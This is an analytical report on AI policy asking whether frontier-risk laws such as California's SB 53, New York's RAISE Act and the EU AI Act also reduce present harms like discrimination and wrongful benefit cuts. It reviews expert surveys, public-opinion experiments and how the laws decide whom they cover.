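# Whether governance tools built for catastrophic AI risk also reduce present AI harms

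## The two agendas, the shared tools and the laws in force

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company practices that constrain how people build and use artificial intelligence. In the past few years legislatures have added rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. California enacted the first American statute of this kind in September 2025, New York followed within months, and the European Union's version has applied since August 2025. Broadly, these laws require companies to publish how they manage severe risks and to report certain incidents to the authorities, and some protect employees who raise concerns. Campaigners also want outside audits and limits on the power of the largest AI companies.

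Lawmakers wrote these laws mostly with disasters in mind. AI also does less visible harm today, for example when a welfare agency's software wrongly stops someone's payments or a hiring tool marks down applicants because of where they grew up. People disagree about whether rules for disasters help in those cases, and the disagreement follows an older split between two groups of researchers and campaigners.

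The first group is usually called AI safety. Its members work to prevent events that could kill large numbers of people, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design. They also work to prevent loss of control, in which operators cannot stop an AI system from pursuing goals they did not choose. California and New York law use the term "catastrophic risk" for part of what concerns this group, defining it as the risk that one of the most advanced models contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident and in one of a few listed ways.

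The second group is usually called AI ethics, and many of its campaigners come from human-rights and civil-liberties organisations. It works on discrimination, unlawful surveillance, wrongful denial of benefits, psychological injury and the exploitation of people who have little power to object. These can be called present harms, and they include damage from automated systems that are not advanced.

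### How far apart the two fields are

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) tried to measure the distance between AI ethics and AI safety research. They collected 3,555 papers, with a cut-off of 9 July 2025. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own, so they extended an earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 papers.

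A language model then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly it takes up the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it joins the concerns of both fields in one framework. Together the scores place a paper in one of four modes. In radical confrontation, writers try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they ignore it. In compartmentalised coexistence, the two camps share a conference or a committee and acknowledge each other politely, but pursue separate agendas. In critical bridging, writers set out the disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together.

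Of the papers, 95.4% fell under disengagement. Of the remaining 163, 72 fell under coexistence, 59 under bridging and 32 under confrontation. The ethics papers leaned more towards confrontation, and the safety papers towards coexistence and bridging.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scale gives the lowest engagement mark to any paper that never mentions the other field. Someone writing about a training algorithm may have had no reason to mention it. The 95.4% figure therefore doesn't separate refusal from ordinary specialisation. It also covers only research papers, which are a poor guide to how campaign groups or legislative staff behave. The data support a narrower conclusion, that open hostility is rare in print, at under 1% of the papers.

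Their findings about subject matter bear more directly on legislation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discuss. As one would expect, ethics researchers concentrated on injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers concentrated on anticipating what more capable systems might do. But both fields worry a good deal about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore argue for bridging problems, but not communities or worldviews, because they think bridging those may be neither feasible nor desirable. Bridging problems is enough for someone drafting a rule, since a legislature can pass an incident-reporting duty with the votes of people who want it for different reasons.

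### The case for common tools

The tools are incident reports, published safety plans, whistleblower protection, outside audits and limits on corporate power. The argument that all five serve both agendas starts from a shared obstacle, which is that companies know far more about their systems than anyone who might restrain them. Through mandatory reports, authorities learn of failures they would otherwise miss. An engineer with legal protection can disclose a biased product as readily as a dangerous one, and an auditor with access to a system could examine it for either fault. A company with less market and political power is also less able to ignore complaints of any kind. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come close to this position, but they support joint work on shared problems, which is a weaker claim than saying that any particular statute serves both ends.

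Some campaigners already address both agendas. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Its signatories include over 50 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, among them former heads of state, Nobel and Turing prize winners and human-rights experts. The accompanying explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, puts mass surveillance and social scoring in the same category as help with biological weapons, self-replicating AI and irreversible loss of human control.

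The explainer divides the prohibitions into two types. Red lines on uses apply to the people who employ AI. For example, a police force may not run mass surveillance in public spaces even if its software can do it. Red lines on behaviours apply to those who design the system, who would have to show in advance that it will not cross the line even when a user orders it to. Surveillance appears under both headings. The explainer also concedes that the makers of many current language models probably could not prove compliance, which is a large practical difficulty.

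Governments are still some way from agreement. In July 2026 the human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital urged states to adopt red lines at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in late November Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, wrote that Brussels was interested in a global AI deal after the American midterm elections.

### The critics' answer

In *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, part of a Just Security symposium on AI and human rights, a group of human-rights advocates argue that talk of "existential risk" has drawn attention away from harms that civil society spent a decade documenting, such as risk scoring in criminal justice, facial recognition in public places and automated decisions in welfare. They point out that many signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training were building the technology. They see "AI safety" as currently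 distracting from the harm AI does, which falls hardest on people who are already marginalised. They also complain that recent laws and treaties exempt some of the most harmful uses, partly on grounds of national security.

Their programme overlaps with the five tools more than the rhetoric suggests. They call mandatory transparency fundamental, and they want both developers and users of AI to carry out human-rights impact assessments. They also want bodies with the power to order remedies. The concentration of computing power, chips and infrastructure in a few corporations is one of their main targets. They differ from the safety camp mainly in where they would start. They would apply existing human-rights law to any system that is causing damage, new or old, and they want people to be able to refuse AI altogether in some areas of life.

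*Drawing the Line* (Global Partners Digital, 2026) describes the harms of AI as "not a distant risk but a present reality". It separates harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent to a system's purpose, for which no safeguard is sufficient, and puts biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing in the second group. The five tools are less suited to this group, because most of them work by exposing failures. If a camera network tracks demonstrators accurately, an auditor could certify that it works as specified, and no engineer would file an incident report. The useful instrument in such a case is a prohibition or a court applying rights law.

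### Who builds, who uses, and how the law tells them apart

There is also a simpler problem with how legislators have defined whom the new laws cover. A developer is an organisation that trains a model, which means adjusting it on large amounts of data until it performs well. A deployer is an organisation, such as an employer, bank, police force or welfare agency, that uses an AI system on people. One company can be both, but often the developer and deployer have no direct contact, and one or two software vendors may stand between them.

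General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, can do many different tasks, and other firms build products on them. Plenty of consequential software instead uses only a small model that does one job, such as ranking loan applications.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and legislators use it as a rough stand-in for the model's capability. The Californian law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including operations used in later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

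Suppose a county welfare office buys a program that scores claims for likely fraud, which the vendor trained on the county's past cases with a tiny fraction of that computing power. Even if the program wrongly cut off benefits to a few hundred families, SB 53 would impose no duties on the vendor, whose model is far too small, or on the county, which trained no model. Adding audits to such a law would not help the families unless the legislature also changed whom it covers.

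The EU AI Act regulates both general-purpose models and what it calls high-risk uses, with separate rules for the latter that apply whatever the size of the model. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses credit as examples of high-risk uses. It also mentions public benefits as one area where people may struggle to find out whether a system has treated them unfairly.

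### The laws in December 2026

| Regime | What brings someone under it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Training a model above the compute threshold, with further duties for companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Being a large developer of frontier models | Final text March 2026; in force from January 2027 |
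| EU AI Act, model rules | Supplying a general-purpose model in the EU | Apply since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Supplying or using AI in a listed sensitive area, or as a safety component of a regulated product | Delayed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products |
| Digital Services Act, EU | Running an online platform or similar service | Applies in full since February 2024 |
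| Council of Europe convention on AI | Ratification by a state, which must then control AI use by its public bodies | Open for signature since September 2024; takes effect only after five ratifications and binds only states that ratify |
| Colorado's AI law | Using AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring | 2024 Act replaced by a weaker law, signed 14 May 2026 |

Most of the rules that apply to the largest developers are in force or soon will be, but two of the laws that most directly address discrimination and denial of services, the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's AI Act, have been postponed or cut back.

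In Europe the immediate cause was a delay in technical standards, which legislators gave as one reason for moving the dates. Companies can show that they meet the high-risk rules by following harmonised standards, detailed specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, those bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard came out only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

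Parliament's position on the amendment to the AI Act, which officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 16 June 2026, and the Council's decision is dated 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the high-risk rules for listed uses would otherwise have begun to apply.

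The rules for general-purpose AI models went ahead without harmonised standards. The Commission has not requested any for these models and points companies to a code of practice in the meantime. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, sent its first formal requests to model companies on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the rules. By late November, Uuk reported, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

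The EU still addresses present harms. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, including bans on social scoring and on building facial-recognition databases by scraping images from the internet, and they apply to models of any size. The same amendment that delayed the high-risk rules also added a ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It took effect this month. The gap is in the large class of risky but permitted uses, such as the fraud-scoring program, that neither the bans nor the model rules cover.

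### Federal pre-emption in the United States

American state laws also face the threat of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress has not passed a statute that does this for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes what the federal government has tried instead. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, asked for comment on a proposed statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the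 agency has no such authority.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 Act. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the Act with a law that relies mainly on notice. EPIC complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

Congress has been working on a different target. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covered a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On 23 July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents as a national framework for the most advanced AI. The House referred it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had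 cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers involving three of the five shared tools: risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It exempts generally applicable law, protections for minors and state rules for deployers, so states could still regulate much of the area where present harms occur. The two federal efforts therefore affect different agendas. The executive branch has targeted laws like Colorado's, while the bill would restrict states that want to regulate frontier developers more strictly than California has. The word "new" might exempt existing obligations, though a court would have to decide that.

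Trahan now wants a softer version. A summary she published on 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the proposal's chances there. If it passed, someone would still have to decide which of two laws protects people more. Broadband Breakfast also questions whether the exceptions for privacy and civil-rights law would hold if courts read "developer" broadly. The vendor of the fraud-scoring program trained its own model, so on a broad enough reading it is a developer too, and a state that ordered it to audit the program for bias might have to defend that order in federal court.

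## How to test whether a tool reduces both kinds of harm

The claim that tools built for catastrophic risk also reduce present harms can mean at least three things, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

The claim that a tool reduces both kinds of harm can mean that the same statute covers both. SB 53, with its current thresholds and definitions, would have to help someone who lost a job offer to a biased hiring tool and also lower the chance of a biological attack. Anyone can test this by taking a real harm and checking which of the statute's duties apply to it.

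The claim that a tool reduces both kinds of harm can mean that the same type of tool works for both. For example, incident reporting might reduce both discrimination and dangerous failures if legislators wrote a separate reporting rule for each, with its own list of companies and its own definition of an incident. The relevant evidence is how reporting rules have performed in both areas, so a frontier AI law that ignores discrimination is not evidence against this claim.

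The claim that a tool reduces both kinds of harm can also mean that work on one agenda helps the other, which is a spillover. An office that hires engineers to inspect frontier models could later lend those engineers to a civil-rights investigation, and parents who campaigned over chatbots might support rules on biological weapons. Spillover could happen even if no law addressed both agendas, but showing it would take years of records on budgets, staff and votes.

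Evidence that a type of tool can reduce both kinds of harm doesn't show that a particular law does, though people often use it that way. For example, a supporter may argue that a frontier AI law helps welfare claimants because audits are good at exposing bias. Even if they are, the law might not require audits of welfare software.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) provide the theoretical basis for the same-type claim in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They propose 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and call each one "process-based and fully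 risk-agnostic".

They are right about the form of the rules, since a duty to report incidents need not mention either pathogens or job applicants. But whoever drafts the duty has to state who must report and what counts as an incident, and most of the 15 rules are for developers of frontier systems. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for such rules on the ground that, at worst, a mistake makes some companies do "more paperwork than regulators may have intended". This defense only addresses the mistake of covering a harmless company. With present harms, the more worrying mistake is to leave out a small model that is hurting people.

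### Five questions to ask of a rule

A rule helps a particular person only if several conditions hold at once. They can be put as five questions:

1. Does the rule cover the responsible actor? This is whoever could have prevented the harm, whether developer, deployer or a vendor in between.
2. Does it cover the model or use? A company that trains a frontier model may also sell small models that fall below the threshold.
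3. Does the harm meet the definition? A statute may count only deaths, or only damage above a certain sum.
4. Does the information reach someone who can act? A risk assessment that stays in the company's files does not.
5. Can that body stop or repair the harm? It may need power to order a system's withdrawal, reopen past decisions or award compensation.

The first two questions depend on a bill's scope, the third on its definitions, the fourth on its reporting and publication duties, and the fifth on its enforcement powers. A drafter who answers "no" to a question therefore knows which clause to change.

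Suppose a teenager has a breakdown after months of conversation with a chatbot, which a large company runs on its own frontier model. SB 53 covers both the company and the model, but the safety plan it makes the company publish is about catastrophic risk, and harm to one person is far too small to count. The county's fraud-scoring program falls outside the law however harm is defined, because SB 53 covers neither the county nor its vendor. A wider definition of harm would therefore help the teenager but not the families who lost their benefits.

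The first two questions are especially hard to answer for discrimination. Fairness researchers broadly agree that what is fair depends on context, and a general-purpose model has no single context. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore specifies processes for a system's providers and deployers instead of prescribing fair outcomes. A rule that binds only providers leaves out deployers, who know whether the software is ranking job applicants or recommending films.

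The questions suit tools that expose problems better than they suit limits on corporate power. A merger rule, for example, changes what a company can do whether or not anyone has reported a particular harm, so the fourth question matters much less.

### How the shares multiply

A rule can do reasonably well on every question and still reach very few harms. The table shows what share of present harms and catastrophic risks passes each question under an imaginary frontier law. The figures are illustrative, and each "pass" is a share of the cases that passed the previous question.

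| Question | Present harms: pass | Present harms: still left | Catastrophic risks: pass | Catastrophic risks: still left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the responsible actor | 40% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Covers the model or use | 50% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Harm meets the definition | 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Information reaches someone who can act | 60% | 6% | 80% | 72% |
| That body can stop or repair the harm | 50% | 3% | 50% | 36% |

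The catastrophic column starts at 100% because California's definition counts only risks to which a frontier model contributes, so the developer and the model are covered almost automatically. No figure in the present-harm column is very low, yet only 3 harms in 100 pass every step. Even if 80% passed each step, only 33% would pass them all. Supporters of this hypothetical law could truthfully say that it reduces both kinds of harm, although it is twelve times as likely to address a catastrophic harm as a present one.

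The arithmetic also shows which amendment would help most. Better whistleblower rules might raise the information share from 60% to 90%, which would raise the total from 3% to 4.5%. Doubling the share of responsible actors from 40% to 80% would raise the total to 6%, if the later shares stayed the same. If any share is zero, as in the county's program, improving the others leaves the total at zero.

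This model is crude and can underestimate or overestimate a law's effect. It leaves out deterrence, where a company takes more care because it knows outsiders will read its records, so the harms prevented never become cases to count. Casper and colleagues emphasize deterrence. They point out that lawyers now warn companies against writing dangers down, since an engineer's email about a design fault can turn up in court, and argue that mandatory documentation would reverse the incentive. The model also counts some cases that a newspaper report or a lawsuit would have put right without the rule, and it gives every harm equal weight. It is good for finding the weakest step in a law but poor for forecasting the law's total effect.

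### What experts expect of the tools

The best evidence that the same types of tool suit both agendas is a survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). Of the 303 experts invited, 76 took part. They specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each of 27 measures that companies could take, they indicated how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination.

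Across the four risks, 70–91% agreed that incident reporting would work, 62–87% that outside audits before a model's release would, and 66–75% that whistleblower protection would. These ranges don't show how bias compares with the risk closest to the catastrophic agenda, which is the comparison that matters most here. The percentages below combine those who agreed strongly and somewhat.

| Measure (Uuk and colleagues) | Bias and discrimination | CBRN risks |
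|---|---|---|
| Access to models for vetted outside researchers | 80% | 82% |
| Outside audits before release | 79% | 87% |
| Risk assessment before release | 78% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protection | 70% | 75% |
| Incident reporting | 70% | 91% |
| Sharing safety cases (arguments that a model is safe) | 62% | 67% |
| Identity checks on customers | 39% | 70% |
| Advanced information security | 36% | 66% |
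| Restrictions on a model's capabilities | 33% | 75% |

Respondents' support for capability limits, customer checks and security falls sharply when the risk is bias. This makes sense, because discrimination seldom depends on someone stealing a model or a customer learning something dangerous. Since respondents did not approve of everything, their continued support for audits and whistleblower protection is more informative.

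Incident reporting is the exception among the shared tools. It ranked sixth of the 27 measures for bias but first for each of the other three risks. Of the 76 experts, 53 endorsed it for bias and 69 for CBRN risks. Four of the five measures ranked above it for bias let outsiders examine the model or see how the company tests it. Incident reporting probably ranked lower for bias because a single case often doesn't reveal discrimination. A rejected applicant sees one rejection, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions.

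None of this is evidence that the tools have reduced any harm. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that each measure was a legal requirement, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. In effect, the experts assumed that the answer to each of the five questions was "yes" and then judged whether the tool would help. The survey also asked only about providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it did not cover hiring tools and fraud scores built on small models. The answers suggest what a well-drafted rule might achieve in favourable conditions, but not how many harms a real statute would reach.

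The survey has ordinary problems too. Three-quarters of those invited did not take part, and only 7.9% of those who did worked in industry. All 76 respondents rated the measures for bias, so the bias figures include the opinions of people who specialise in pathogens or power grids. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. The survey was done before any of the frontier laws applied, so respondents could not draw on their results.

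### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study that bears on who should be covered. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, the study consulted 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to dangerous capabilities. Unlike respondents to the earlier survey, these experts rated only the risks they knew about, except in a question about their overall concerns.

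For nearly all 24 risks, the median expert rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at 4 or 5 out of 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Experts rated the public and others affected by AI decisions among the most vulnerable, with little responsibility for addressing the risks. This seems to favour a single statute, since frontier laws cover the companies that experts hold responsible for nearly all the risks.

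The responsibility score is of limited help to a drafter because Saeri and colleagues did not ask separately who ought to act, who is able to act and whose conduct contributes to the harm. A developer might score highly on discrimination because it has money and skilled staff, even if another company's small model made the decision. Saeri and colleagues' explanation of the result relies on weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend), where they argue that the model itself makes the harm possible and a deployer would act too late or do too little. With welfare software, by contrast, the agency sees who lost their payments and can restore them. The panel also gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many of the risks.

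The experts estimated the severity of each risk twice, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. Expected severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. So the panel expected moderate effort to help with both present and catastrophic harms. But the study did not ask which safeguards work. The scenario named no measures, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

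The panel's estimates complicate the division into two agendas. It gave each of the 24 risks, including discrimination, more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even with the pragmatic efforts. The study's examples of a catastrophe include over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, and civilisation-scale damage to rights or democracy. Such experts tend to give higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Still, under the panel's definition a present harm could become a catastrophe by accumulating, whereas California's definition requires enough of the damage to happen in one incident, however many people are hurt overall.

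### Whether one concern crowds out another

Spillover can also be negative. If critics are right that talk of extinction distracts from current harms, a campaign for frontier laws could make those harms worse even if the laws themselves did no damage.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments (with hypotheses and methods published in advance) on 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

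One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, a second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

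In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk increased AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also increased its perceived capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have reduced it. The third experiment found a smaller increase of 0.12 points for immediate harm, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In that experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

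In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the corrected p-value of 0.051 was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment found a change of +0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, while participants in the second rated only one statement of each kind. The article's title is somewhat firmer than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

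Others have claimed more than the study supports. In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong cited it to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, which only weakly resembles years of news coverage.

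Concern about present harms may build public support for work on catastrophic risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about harms closer to home. They tested messages on 1,063 people. The harms they mention are lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. A coalition built on those worries would not necessarily press for audits of fraud scores or limits on facial recognition, because these technologies mainly affect people with less political influence. Messages that raise concern in a test also may not change how people vote.

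### Public attention and legislative attention

A survey respondent can rate two risks highly without choosing between them. A legislature has limited hearing days and few staff able to draft a technical bill, and after passing one AI law, members may feel they have dealt with the subject. Companies can also influence which bill gets the time, and they may find duties about rare disasters easier to accept than duties about products already on sale. Bills on catastrophic risk could therefore displace bills on bias even if public concern about bias did not change.

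The survey experiments don't measure effects on funding, expertise or regulatory attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, treats their result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves those wider effects open. It presents the result alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

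Critics still have to show each causal step. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into its premises and tests them one at a time. One premise is that talk of extinction distracts by feeding hype and investment. Even if investment rose, the talk may not have caused it, since the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction. Even if the talk did cause it, more investment would not necessarily mean less work on present harms. Similarly, a frontier statute and a weakened discrimination statute may appear in the same year because of industry lobbying, a change of government or coincidence.

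Counting what governments produce would be a better test than asking the public. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) sorts U.S. federal AI documents by the risks they address, with separate categories for unfair discrimination and for systems that perform worse for some groups, and scores how well each document covers those risks. Repeating such a count every year, with budgets and enforcement cases added, would show whether work on discrimination shrank as work on frontier models grew. The results would still need careful interpretation. Europe's decision to postpone its high-risk rules while its model rules went ahead would look like displacement, although the immediate cause was a delay in technical standards.

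## Choosing which developers, models and uses the rules cover

A law's scope clause settles the first two of the five questions. Legislators have mainly defined scope by the computation used to train a model, by how much a company earns or spends, or by a list of covered uses, such as hiring or credit. Critics of frontier laws object mainly to the computation test because it leaves out most of the software that people complain about today.

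### What each test lets in

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model comes under the strictest model rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU regulator can also consider a model's benchmark results, energy use or reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can flag models that fall below the EU threshold.

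SB 53 also uses company size, but only to distinguish among developers that have already passed the compute test. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, used training cost instead of revenue, with a threshold of $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Use-based laws apply regardless of the model's size. The EU AI Act's high-risk uses include law enforcement, hiring and credit, as Meding notes in *It's complicated* (2025). The software must still be an "AI system", which the Act defines as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A vendor could argue that a simple statistical formula is just arithmetic, so a law meant to cover simple scoring software should include it explicitly.

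Colorado's new law avoids that argument by regulating "automated decision-making technology". According to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, this includes any computation on personal data that produces a score, ranking or prediction used to help make a decision about a person. The law's duties apply when the tool materially influences a "consequential decision" in a listed area. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lists education and employment among these areas and counts job applicants as protected consumers.

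Colorado also shows that a law can have a suitable scope and still do little. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that legislators removed the old Act's impact assessments, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that they removed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies must still give people information, keep documentation and respect certain consumer rights.

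Rules that list the uses they cover miss any use legislators leave out. In 2026 Colorado's legislature considered three bills to restrict police access to data that could identify people, including one on the location histories that licence-plate readers collect. It postponed all three indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*.

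### Why compute is a poor guide to discrimination

The critics start from the premise that fairness depends on context. Raman and colleagues give the example of a model that its developer has "de-biased" so that it never produces racist language. Such a model may be useless for finding clauses in old American property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a house.

Training compute is fixed before anyone uses the model, so it doesn't indicate the context in which the model will be used. A model far below any compute threshold can do serious harm if an organisation uses it for an important decision. Raman and colleagues cite logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, which can discriminate severely in credit or hiring.

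A logistic regression for hiring multiplies each fact about an applicant (x₁, x₂ and so on) by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), that the applicant is a good candidate. It learns the weights from past decisions. If managers used to reject people with career breaks, the model gives career breaks a negative weight, which lowers many mothers' scores even if the data doesn't include applicants' sex.

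Fitting such a model to 100,000 past applications, with 50 facts about each person and 100 passes through the data, takes roughly 2 billion operations. The EU's compute threshold is about five million billion times higher. A threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover much ordinary office software. The critics conclude that no compute threshold can set the scope of a discrimination law.

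Raman and colleagues would instead judge the whole system, including the people and procedures around the model, on four things: how severe the harm is, whether people can avoid the system, how widely it operates and which groups bear the burden. Software that allocates organs for transplant would score high on severity, and patients can hardly opt out, although it needs little compute. These criteria describe the harm much better than a FLOP count does, but they are much harder to apply, because a company can look up its training compute but may disagree in good faith with a regulator about severity. Raman and colleagues accept that compute may matter more in rules for developers, and that it can serve as a rough proxy for some catastrophic risks.

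### Small models and deliberate misuse

Small models also make it easier to harm people on purpose. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which increasingly run on consumer hardware. Using scores for more than 5,000 open language models, Puri found that the size needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen about tenfold in a year.

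Puri then took real campaigns, including disinformation around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars, and broke them into the text, images and audio they would require. Consumer-grade machines could generate the content for nearly all of them. Ten V100s, an older data-centre chip, would be enough for even the highest estimates and cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. The original DeepNude app, which made fake nude images, ran on a lightweight image model.

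The simulations measure the cost of generating the material, and Puri concedes that it is "not totally proven" that models this small would make the campaigns succeed. The figures also cover the compute needed to run a model, whereas the laws count the compute used to train it. But most models of this size probably fall below the training thresholds too. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 30 billion parameters would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

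Tightening compute limits alone would hurt legitimate users. Puri found that ordinary work, such as transcribing customer calls, detecting spam or training a recommendation engine, took more compute than any of the simulated campaigns. Widening the scope of the rules would also do little about fraudsters, who are already breaking the law. It would help mainly by giving duties to the companies that publish the models fraudsters use.

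### What "systemic risk" means in EU law

A developer whose model passes the EU's compute threshold must consider "systemic risks", which Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, divide the definition into three parts. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products other companies build on the model.

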